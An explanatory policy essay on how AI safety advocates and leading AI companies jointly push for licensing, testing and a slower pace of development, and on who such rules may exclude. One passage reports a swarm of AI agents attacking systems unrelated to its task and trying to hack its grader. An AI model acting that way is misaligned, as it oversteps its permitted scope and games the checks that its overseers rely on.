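# Who gets excluded when safety advocates and leading AI companies write AI rules together

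## The alliance and the three kinds of rule

Since 2023, two groups with different motives have often asked governments for the same rules on artificial intelligence. Safety advocates are people and groups who want AI rules mainly to prevent catastrophic harm, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI systems. Incumbents are the few companies that already build and sell the most advanced models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked US senators for an agency that would license AI systems and could revoke licences. According to Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Microsoft's president soon argued for licensing too, and Google's chief executive called for regulation. Altman and other executives also signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

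Several groups have a stake in the answer. Smaller developers train models, or build products on other companies' models, with far less money and staff than the leading companies. Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. University researchers study models that they mostly could not afford to train. Most governments have no leading AI company under their jurisdiction, including nearly all of those in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania).

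The alliance's two camps, safety advocates and leading AI companies, overlap. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, counts the company among the "safety advocates" in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, decided that their size depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and helped found a company that would build carefully and push its rivals to do the same. He admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Others collaborate while staying in their own camp. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the case for regulating frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability at their time. Its 24 co-authors included staff of OpenAI,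 Google DeepMind and Microsoft alongside academics, policy researchers and lawyers.

### What each rule requires, and when

Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this "approval regulation" and require approval before training, before the release of a model's weights, and before the company opens access through an API, an online connection that lets customers use a model without holding a copy of it. The developer has to show by tests and analysis that the model is safe. Mark and Scher borrow the design from three US agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of an aircraft and, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory work through clinical trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues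 one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it.

A government can also introduce licensing in steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lays out a sequence in which companies first notify the government of a planned frontier training run, later must submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually may have to wait for a regulator's approval, as rocket launch operators do. Amodei's proposal is close to the last step. He proposes that qualified outsiders test the largest models for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three) and that the government have the power to block a release. This seems slightly weaker than a licence, because a company could release a tested model without waiting for approval unless an official objected. That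 difference may matter a good deal to a firm without the cash to sit through a long review.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Regulators count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that computers perform while training a model. The threshold determines only which models a rule covers, and the rule itself sets the consequences. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals by researchers for thresholds in international agreements, four of which give figures. Two of those four would allow the same training run under a licence or monitoring, and the other two would prohibit it.

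Computation appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to measure and tends to rise with a model's abilities. Its defenders make modest claims for it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats it as an imperfect way to pick out systems for closer review, and *Beyond Training* (2026) treats it as a useful pre-screen that leaves out whatever happens after training. Anderljung and colleagues noted early on that better data or a new algorithm can produce a leading model with less computation.

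A computation threshold appeals to smaller developers because it can exempt them, but the exemption may not last. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. Unless the threshold is raised, other developers will be able to afford a level of computation that only the richest companies could afford when legislators chose it.

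Liability is the legal responsibility to pay for harm after it happens, and it requires no permission beforehand. How heavily it burdens a defendant depends on what the injured person has to prove. Under the ordinary standard of negligence, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the defendant pays however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil illustrates strict liability with a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand and rubble from somebody's dynamite, and he would treat the development of frontier AI in much the same way.

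The prospect of paying for harm also affects a company's decisions before anything goes wrong, though how well this works is disputed. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the core problem, that developers put other people at risk, and he rejects the view that it should merely fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of the people Weil was answering, has since argued in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability alone can have perverse effects. Society relies on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own models, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to avoid looking or to keep quiet about what they find. Much depends on a guess about whether a company that expects to pay for harm will investigate harder or avoid finding out. Ramakrishnan's worry seems more serious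 for new and poorly understood dangers, where hardly anyone outside the company could find out what it had missed.

### Why an industry might want a rule

The economist George Stigler offered an explanation for why companies ask for regulation of their own business. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation and that officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. The state has a power to coerce that even its most powerful citizen lacks. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. Subsidies attract newcomers who then claim a share of the money, while control over entry keeps them out. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

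In Stigler's account, voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little and would spend more than that on finding out and objecting, while the companies have a great deal to gain. He also thought that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the largest firms don't collect all the gains. When the US government allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent.

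This process, in which an industry shapes its own regulation for its benefit, is usually called regulatory capture. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase, and they think his evidence is much weaker than his thesis requires. For instance, he found that states set tighter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short and trucks competed with trains. But long hauls are typical of thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have produced the same pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes most new technology laws and expects the big technology companies to shape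 them, yet he too says that capture does not make all regulation futile or malign.

Stigler's theory does little to explain how such a rule wins public support. Bruce Yandle, an American economist, came to that question while reviewing proposed federal regulations in the late 1970s. He expected to find officials who needed a lesson in economics, but many of them knew the subject well, and some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they have no legal competition for one day a week. Regulators are also content because a simple ban is easy to administer.

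Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* generalized the story, arguing that lasting social regulation needs both groups, the Baptists to make a public moral case and the bootleggers to supply money and quiet political work. It also stressed that the bootleggers care about details that the Baptists may hardly notice. A bootlegger would never support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because he wants fewer competitors but just as many customers. He can also count on the Baptists to monitor enforcement at no cost to himself.

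Yandle's favourite pollution case shows how much one detail of a rule can matter. The US Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust, whether or not the plant burned dirty coal. A utility might otherwise have cut its emissions by buying low-sulphur coal from the western states, but once it had to install a scrubber anyway, the cleaner coal lost much of its advantage. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups celebrated the law. Western coal miners and electricity consumers lost by it.

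The allies can all be acting in good faith. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that opposes most AI safety legislation and applies Yandle's theory to it, calls many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere". Yandle himself acknowledged in *Reason* that Altman's appeal for regulation "may well be altruistic". A rule can also be good even if some of its supporters profit from it. Scrubbers were expensive, but EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, describes them as the most effective means of reducing the pollution in question. Whether the 1977 rule was good depends on what a plain limit on emissions would have achieved, and at what price. Knowing who supported the rule does not settle that, but it is a fair reason to read the details closely.

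### Four ways to end up outside

The least visible kind of exclusion is *paying more*. Small firms are allowed to compete, but much of the cost of compliance is the same for firms of any size, and a small firm has fewer sales to spread it over. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that this happens even with rules that improve safety on balance. Large drug companies can bear the expense of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller banks left the business after the US Congress tightened banking rules in 2010.

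*Losing access* happens to people who use a product and may never have made one. If a regulator stops the release of a model's weights, the developer loses a product, and so does every laboratory and start-up that would have downloaded it, though no rule mentions them. Yandle describes a similar case in the Pacific Northwest. In the early 1990s, protection of the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal timberland to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres, lumber prices rose sharply, and its quarterly profit was 81 percent higher than a year earlier. A developer can also escape one kind of exclusion and suffer another. A start-up far below a compute threshold has no obligations to the regulator, but it may still lose the open-weight model on which it built its product.

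*Having no say* means being left out when a rule is written, which may or may not do harm, depending on what the people writing it decide. Companies that do not exist yet cannot lobby, as the R Street Institute notes, whereas incumbents have already organised politically. Dickinson describes a further bias, in which officials who lack technical knowledge ask the companies that have it, and those companies tend to offer their own practices as the standard. The government of a country without a leading AI company may find that a foreign legislature has decided which models its own citizens can use.

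*Being barred outright* is the simplest kind of exclusion, and it does not always affect the weakest. The Civil Aeronautics Board turned away newcomers that wanted to become airlines. But a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* contain, would stop the richest companies first and would not affect a university laboratory that could never have paid for such a run.

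## The view that safety rules protect the largest companies

Some critics of AI regulation think that safety rules would shut out challengers to a few large companies, and that this is a large part of why those companies ask for the rules. Their argument starts with Altman's request for licences in May 2023. Yandle, writing in *Reason*, thought Altman might be playing both parts in Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Altman was a Baptist because he appealed to the need to protect humanity, and a potential bootlegger because a company that helps to choose the standards for everyone has a head start in meeting them. Yandle found a precedent in Elizabeth I, who gave printing rights to a member of the printers' guild in an unsuccessful attempt to censor the press.

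Besides worrying about licences, Yandle expected AI regulation to become a permanent conversation among leading companies, officials and interest groups. Part of it would take place in "sandboxes", where companies try out new products alongside regulators and can learn what their competitors are developing. He thought this would encourage cartel-like behaviour and weaken the incentive to invent anything radically new. He wrote that conventional rules have their own problems, but they set limits and leave companies to compete within them.

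The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took up the theory in a June 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He used Prohibition as his example, where Yandle had used Sunday closing laws, and judged both groups much more harshly. He called the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators", and wrote that the bootleggers usually win. He suspected that some apparent Baptists were also bootleggers, paid by universities, think tanks and activist groups to attack AI. In a passage that Fudzilla (2023) quoted, he wrote that large technology companies stood to gain from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition from start-ups and open source.

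Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models, worried about power more than profit. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, began with a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that company staff and academics had written together. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. If a regulator insists on a guarantee, he argued, companies will keep the full model to themselves and sell the public a narrow, filtered service. People inside the company could still retrain the full model, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead would grow. Governments, large corporations and criminals would want the full model too, and they could train one (for about $100 million at the time) or steal one. Ordinary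 users and small developers would be locked out.

Howard considered two futures. If AI stops improving, the rules will turn out to have been unnecessary and a few companies may capture a fairly valuable market, which he thought "we can live with". If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the same rules will put it in very few hands. His argument therefore gets stronger the more one believes safety advocates' forecasts, unlike capture theory alone, which is about prices and profits.

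Other parts of the essay are weaker. Howard claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But a company can use a model internally long before releasing it, and automated AI research, one of Amodei's four dangers, would happen during that internal use. Howard also said there was time, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1 percent. That estimate looks badly dated in late 2026. Faster progress weakens his case for waiting, but it makes his question about who holds the full models more urgent.

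### How a safety rule could favour incumbents

The simplest part of the mechanism is that compliance has a fixed cost. If tests, documents, audits and lawyers cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual sales would spend 0.05 percent of its sales on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25 percent.

A discretionary permit is harder for a start-up to budget for than a known cost, because an official may take three months or two years to decide, or may refuse. Howard noted that under licensing, newcomers would need permission before developing a model as good as the current best, while the companies that already had such models kept selling them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended licensing by comparing it to a driving test. The comparison works only if the AI test also has published criteria and a modest fee, so that nearly every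 competent applicant can pass.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, gives an example from finance in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a Cohere post of September 2026. The US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings in 1975 and gave official status to three rating firms, but it never told other firms how to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, Gomez writes, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The example illustrates how long a closed list can last when other firms don't know how to join it. The parallel is imperfect because the rating firms were outside evaluators, separate from the companies they graded, so it bears most directly on proposals for a short list of approved organisations to test AI models.

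Standards can also be based on the leading companies' existing practices, the bias Dickinson described. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites Adam Thierer, one of the institute's analysts, as observing that incumbents often write AI regulation. Google's current proposal might favor incumbents in this way. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google wants an industry-funded body under government supervision. Developers would certify their own models to this body before releasing a significantly more capable one. At first, audit firms would check whether each company had followed its own stated process. A company that already has such a process would have little new to do, but a newcomer would have to build one.

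Finally, fear can put customers off a rival's product even without a rule. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's science and technology council, made a similar charge on the All-In podcast in July. He argued that calling Chinese open-weight models tainted by intellectual property theft would scare American developers away from them, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He named two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. His example concerns legal risk more than physical danger, so it supports the argument about safety fears only by analogy.

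Economists call the general strategy *raising rivals' costs*. A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. Suppose a rule adds one cent to the large company's cost of serving a request and ten cents to each small rival's. If the small rivals' costs set the market price, the price rises by nearly ten cents and the large company earns about nine cents more per request. The strategy is profitable from the start because customers pay the higher price, whereas a price war would cost the company money.

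The largest companies gain from safety rules that weaken their rivals only if those rivals are strong enough to hold prices down. Evidence from the R Street Institute suggests that they are. It reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and that the lead has alternated among five or six companies, with about ten others close behind.

The strategy also requires the rule to cost rivals more than it costs the leader, which depends heavily on how the rule is drafted. A rule that applied only to the three richest developers would raise only their costs, which is the reverse of the strategy. R Street responds that companies with better technical knowledge than legislators can influence the legal categories so that the burden falls on someone else. That can happen, but the claim needs evidence for each rule.

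R Street also mentions a defensive motive. A company that expects harsh rules whatever it does may join the drafting to make them milder. It would then publicly support a bill it would never have asked for, and to outsiders it would look much like a company trying to hurt its rivals.

### The cartel charge of 2026

By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. In September Anthropic's Amodei went further and called for companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced models together. He wrote that this would need a waiver from antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to compete less. AI companies approached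 both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to, but objected to what they asked for in return: a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would supersede product liability. The two requests are more worrying together than apart, because an approval process that bound everyone would remove the risk that smaller companies catch up while the leaders slow down. Safety advocates can use the same point to argue for binding rules, since a slowdown that anybody may ignore would not make the world much safer.

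Four consumers have taken the cartel charge to court, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (AP, 2026) reports that the alleged harm is to paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about the waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Altman's remark is more awkward for the defendants, but neither proves an agreement, and Amodei's could equally show that he thought coordination had to wait for permission.

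A slowdown might also suit the companies by saving them money, whatever its effect on rivals. The journalist Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. If so, an agreement to race less would let each company cut its spending without the risk of doing so alone.

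According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, spoke at a Reuters event in Austin in September and criticised people close to OpenAI and Anthropic for funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. He called the push "very dangerous" and said he did not want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". He also said that safety is "a real thing" and that he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic.

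Gomez also used the word cartel. Besides the rating firms, he cited European car makers, who lobbied in 1985 for an exemption from competition law, arguing that cars were complex, safety-critical machines and that their makers should control who sold and serviced them. The car makers' case seems closer to the 2026 request than the bond-rating case does, because in both the car makers' case and the 2026 request the producers themselves gave safety as the reason they should be allowed to cooperate.

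### What the critics would accept

These people agree that capture is a danger but agree on little else. Sacks wants no new approval regime. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that public alarm was "becoming a panic", and he would let product liability and market pressure discipline the companies. Andreessen, in *Why AI will save the world*, would let large AI companies build as fast as they can, provided they get no government-protected cartel. R Street prefers private governance, in which insurers, auditors and standards bodies compete for users' trust. It gives credit-rating agencies as an example, the same industry that Gomez cites as a warning. Both could be right if the trouble in bond ratings came from the closed list of raters. But Gomez also blames the practice of issuers paying for their own ratings, and competition among raters would not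 obviously fix that.

Howard supports new rules on how AI is used. He would regulate high-risk applications such as medicine, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and require safety checks for some of those connections. But he would not hold the maker of a general-purpose tool responsible for what somebody else does with it. Sacks, by contrast, prefers to hold developers liable for their products, so a small open-weight developer would face quite different risks under the two approaches.

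Gomez asks for rules and disputes only who should write them. "AI needs guardrails," he writes. "That is not the dispute and never has been." Hanley and Rao (2026) take a similar position on antitrust in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, but they propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Dropping every safety bill in response to Sacks would not address Gomez's objection.

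### The critics' own interests

Several of these critics have money at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, the companies he expects licences to keep out. Cohere said in its 2023 submission to the *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that its models compete with those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. It has also signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models, as BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports. Gomez argued to Axios (2023) that companies like his, which sell AI to businesses, need different rules from companies that serve consumers.

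Gomez also appeals to fear when it suits him. In June 2026 he warned that renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). Cohere sells its systems to customers who want to avoid American providers. The warning may be sound, but like the ones he objects to, it describes a real danger and comes from someone who sells the alternative.

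Yandle's theory fits the opposition about as well as it fits the alliance. Howard supplies a moral case for openness, and investors and rival companies that would profit from light regulation supply money and influence. Rejecting arguments because of financial interest would rule out Andreessen's along with Altman's, and nobody would learn anything about licences. Competitors are often the first to notice that a rule hurts competition, because it hurts them. Somebody with no stake can check whether a rule costs a small firm more than a large one.

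A speaker's interests matter more when the claim rests on their word. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was "orchestrated". That resignation helped to set off the September debate. It is reasonable to discount a claim about hidden motives until documents or witnesses support it. Lonsdale's position is unusual, because a rule that protected Anthropic from competition should raise the value of his shares. That gives his warning a little extra weight, although he has many other investments and the rules could affect those too.

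### What the view predicts

If safety rules protect incumbents, incumbents should favour the provisions that are hard on smaller firms and resist those that fall only on themselves. General statements of support don't tell us much, since a company might make them out of sincere concern or to protect its market position. The incumbents' stated positions are also less uniform than a cartel would need. Pielemeier and colleagues find that Anthropic wants an agency that can block releases, while Meta rejects any review before release.

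If this view is right, small developers will spend a larger share of their income on compliance than large ones do, even after any exemptions, and some will sell their companies, shut down or never start. If a rule applies only to the richest companies and not to their challengers, the view is wrong about that rule, regardless of what the rule's sponsors hoped to gain.

If safety rules protect the largest companies, they should restrict open-weight models, because a free model that anyone can run limits what a company can charge for access to its own. This prediction is the hardest to use as a test of the view. Safety advocates with no product to sell also want limits on open weights, since a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. A restriction that covered only models with demonstrated dangerous abilities would fit either explanation, but one that also covered weaker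 models, which compete on price and pose no danger, would be much harder to explain as a safety measure.

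## The view that working with the largest companies is justified

Someone can accept most of the critics' claims about capture and still think that safety advocates should work with the largest companies. The argument has three premises: the most capable models pose the most serious dangers, only a few companies can build those models, and regulators cannot write workable rules without knowledge held inside those companies. If all three are true, a law that did not cover the leading developers would miss most of the danger, and a law written without them would probably test for the wrong things.

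### The 2023 proposal

Anderljung and colleagues gave an early and detailed version of the case, beginning with three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, even after release. Developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model that is already in use. And abilities spread, because running a trained model costs far less than training one. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to make one. A regulator who steps in during training therefore has to watch only a handful of companies, instead of everyone who uses the model later.

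AI abilities can spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. Stanford researchers then used LLaMA to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600, though it fell short of the original.

The same examples suggest that the second premise holds only temporarily. Competitors commonly matched or beat a newly announced model within one to two years, and DeepMind had a better model than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. Controlling the leaders may therefore give the regulator a year or two before it has more developers to watch. That time could still be very useful if society uses it to build defences.

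The first premise has exceptions too. Researchers used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and it generated more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues left such systems out of their definition of frontier AI because they thought more targeted laws would suit narrow systems better.

They wanted governments to create a process for setting safety standards, a way to see what developers are doing (through disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection), and a means of enforcement. Under their proposed standards, a developer would test a model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, and restrict its release according to the risk. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer might limit who could receive the weights and watch for trouble for perhaps twelve months. An open-weight developer can't choose who downloads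 its model, so for that developer the limit would amount to a delay.

Licensing was the strictest tool they considered. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, so they reserved it for activities where large-scale harm was a real prospect and milder rules looked inadequate. They argued that a licence might cover development as well as release, since thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally.

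Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations. Four listed OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft, and one Cohere For AI, the research arm of Aidan Gomez's company. A ninth did the work as an OpenAI contractor. The paper notes that neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorse all of it. It also thanks Jeremy Howard, later one of its sharpest critics, for his comments.

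The paper traced the danger of capture to regulators who lack expertise. It proposed involving many interest groups, using independent experts, rotating officials between roles, and making officials wait before they take jobs with companies they have regulated. It also acknowledged that regulation can add to the power of incumbents even when the regulator is expert, and it urged lawmakers to design against this, possibly with subsidies for smaller organisations.

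Their process for writing standards is less careful about this. It would include, at a minimum, ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives, but the list omits small developers. AI developers would pilot the practices that might become standards and eventually law. Dickinson expects incumbents' habits to become everyone's obligations in this way.

### Transparency, then testing, then a slower pace

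Between June and November 2026, Amodei asked for steadily stronger rules, citing the models' new capabilities as the reason.

In June Amodei argued that lawmakers had been right to start with transparency. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee that AI might help somebody make a biological weapon or might escape human control, but it didn't know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. Rules written then could have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He said Anthropic had seen this several times in its own voluntary safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements could put 95 percent of the effort into things that hardly matter. Laws are much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy. So Anthropic first supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents.

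This is good evidence that outsiders can't write a sensible list of tests in advance. It also suggests that the companies can't, which weakens the third premise a little. If Anthropic struggled to write rules for itself, its help doesn't guarantee good rules for others.

He thought transparency alone was no longer enough after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which have to pass technical tests before they can fly commercially. He therefore proposed outside testing and a government power to block releases, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes and need even stricter rules.

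In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the grader that judged its work. Nobody was hurt, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet.

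He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 they could, and he believed that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Frontier companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
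- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

In the November essay, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors who follow the industry, points out that under the outline the government could stop a training run inside a company as well as a release, and calls the combination "close to a license to train". Amodei also prefers capability thresholds, under which an agency holds back a model whose abilities have outgrown its safeguards, to limits on computing power.

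A capability threshold tracks danger more closely than a compute threshold measured in FLOP, but it gives small developers less protection from the rules. A small company that used an efficient algorithm to build a dangerous model with little compute might stay under a compute threshold and still cross a capability threshold.

### The answer to the charge of self-interest

Critics point out that slowing the AI race benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. In response, Amodei has pointed to Anthropic's record, its recent conduct, and the content of the rules he wants.

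Amodei wrote that Anthropic had called for regulation even when this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". In November he added that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check this, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned otherwise.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic postponed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. He said that the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting immediately on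 its successor. The shorter wait still shows that a company will go only so far alone while its rivals are free to continue without one, which is Amodei's own argument for binding rules.

The cost of the delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier that month, and the week before the announcement the price had fallen below the initial $83. On the morning of the announcement, the price rose about 8 percent, to $98.85. One morning's trading proves little, but investors don't seem to have thought the delay was a serious loss.

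Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei's best answer is the content of the proposal. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passages in which he rejects that bargain. A company that complied with the new law would still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The federal law would mostly set minimum standards, and states could go further in most areas. A company seeking protection from lawsuits and state laws would be unlikely to propose these terms. However, Amodei defends fault-based liability, which companies already face, rather than the strict liability Weil proposes, so the outline would not change Anthropic's exposure to lawsuits.

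### What concentration buys and what it costs

AI development may be safer with fewer developers. If five companies can build frontier models, evaluators can work inside all of them, and each company can slow down without falling behind as long as it knows the other four are slowing too. With fifty companies, evaluators have less time for each, thieves have ten times as many places to steal from, and one careless company can make the other forty-nine hurry.

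A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competition lawyers worry about an agreement that shields companies from that competition. Hanley and Rao oppose the antitrust exemption it would need, but a safety advocate may see no other way to get a slowdown before Congress acts.

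Some concentration would probably happen even without safety rules. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Korinek was also a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Training is a very large one-time expense, while each extra customer costs little. If training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $10, a company with 100 million customers spends $20 per customer, and a company with 10 million spends $110.

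Vipra and Korinek want antitrust authorities to keep the market open to challengers, and especially to stop a dominant model company from taking over the products that others build on its models. They also want regulators to enforce safety and other quality standards, because a company with few rivals has less reason to fear unhappy customers. They expect intense competition behind the frontier. If they are right, critics are wrong to compare a licensing system with an open market, since the alternative might be a few giant companies and no safety rules. The market doesn't look like a monopoly yet, because the R Street Institute reports falling prices and frequent changes of leader.

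Political power is harder to assess than prices. Amodei himself raised the danger of corporate political power in June, citing the East India Company and America's Gilded Age as examples of companies capturing a state or beginning to act like one. He doubted that either companies or governments could safely be entrusted with sole control of powerful AI, and wanted checks on both. Anthropic's check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and he said the industry should go further. Such a body might restrain a company's executives, but it gives no vote to start-ups that depend on the company's models.

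When an industry is concentrated in five companies, a regulator can compare one company's account of a risk with the other four companies' accounts, which it couldn't do with a monopolist. But all five may share an interest in what the regulator concludes. The regulator may also hesitate to block a company that supplies a fifth of its country's most advanced AI.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

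The parties to the alliance can support the same bill without settling any of this. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed a term from constitutional law, the *incompletely theorized agreement*, for a deal in which people agree on a policy but leave their disagreement about the reasons unresolved. They argued that this makes sense when the disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way.

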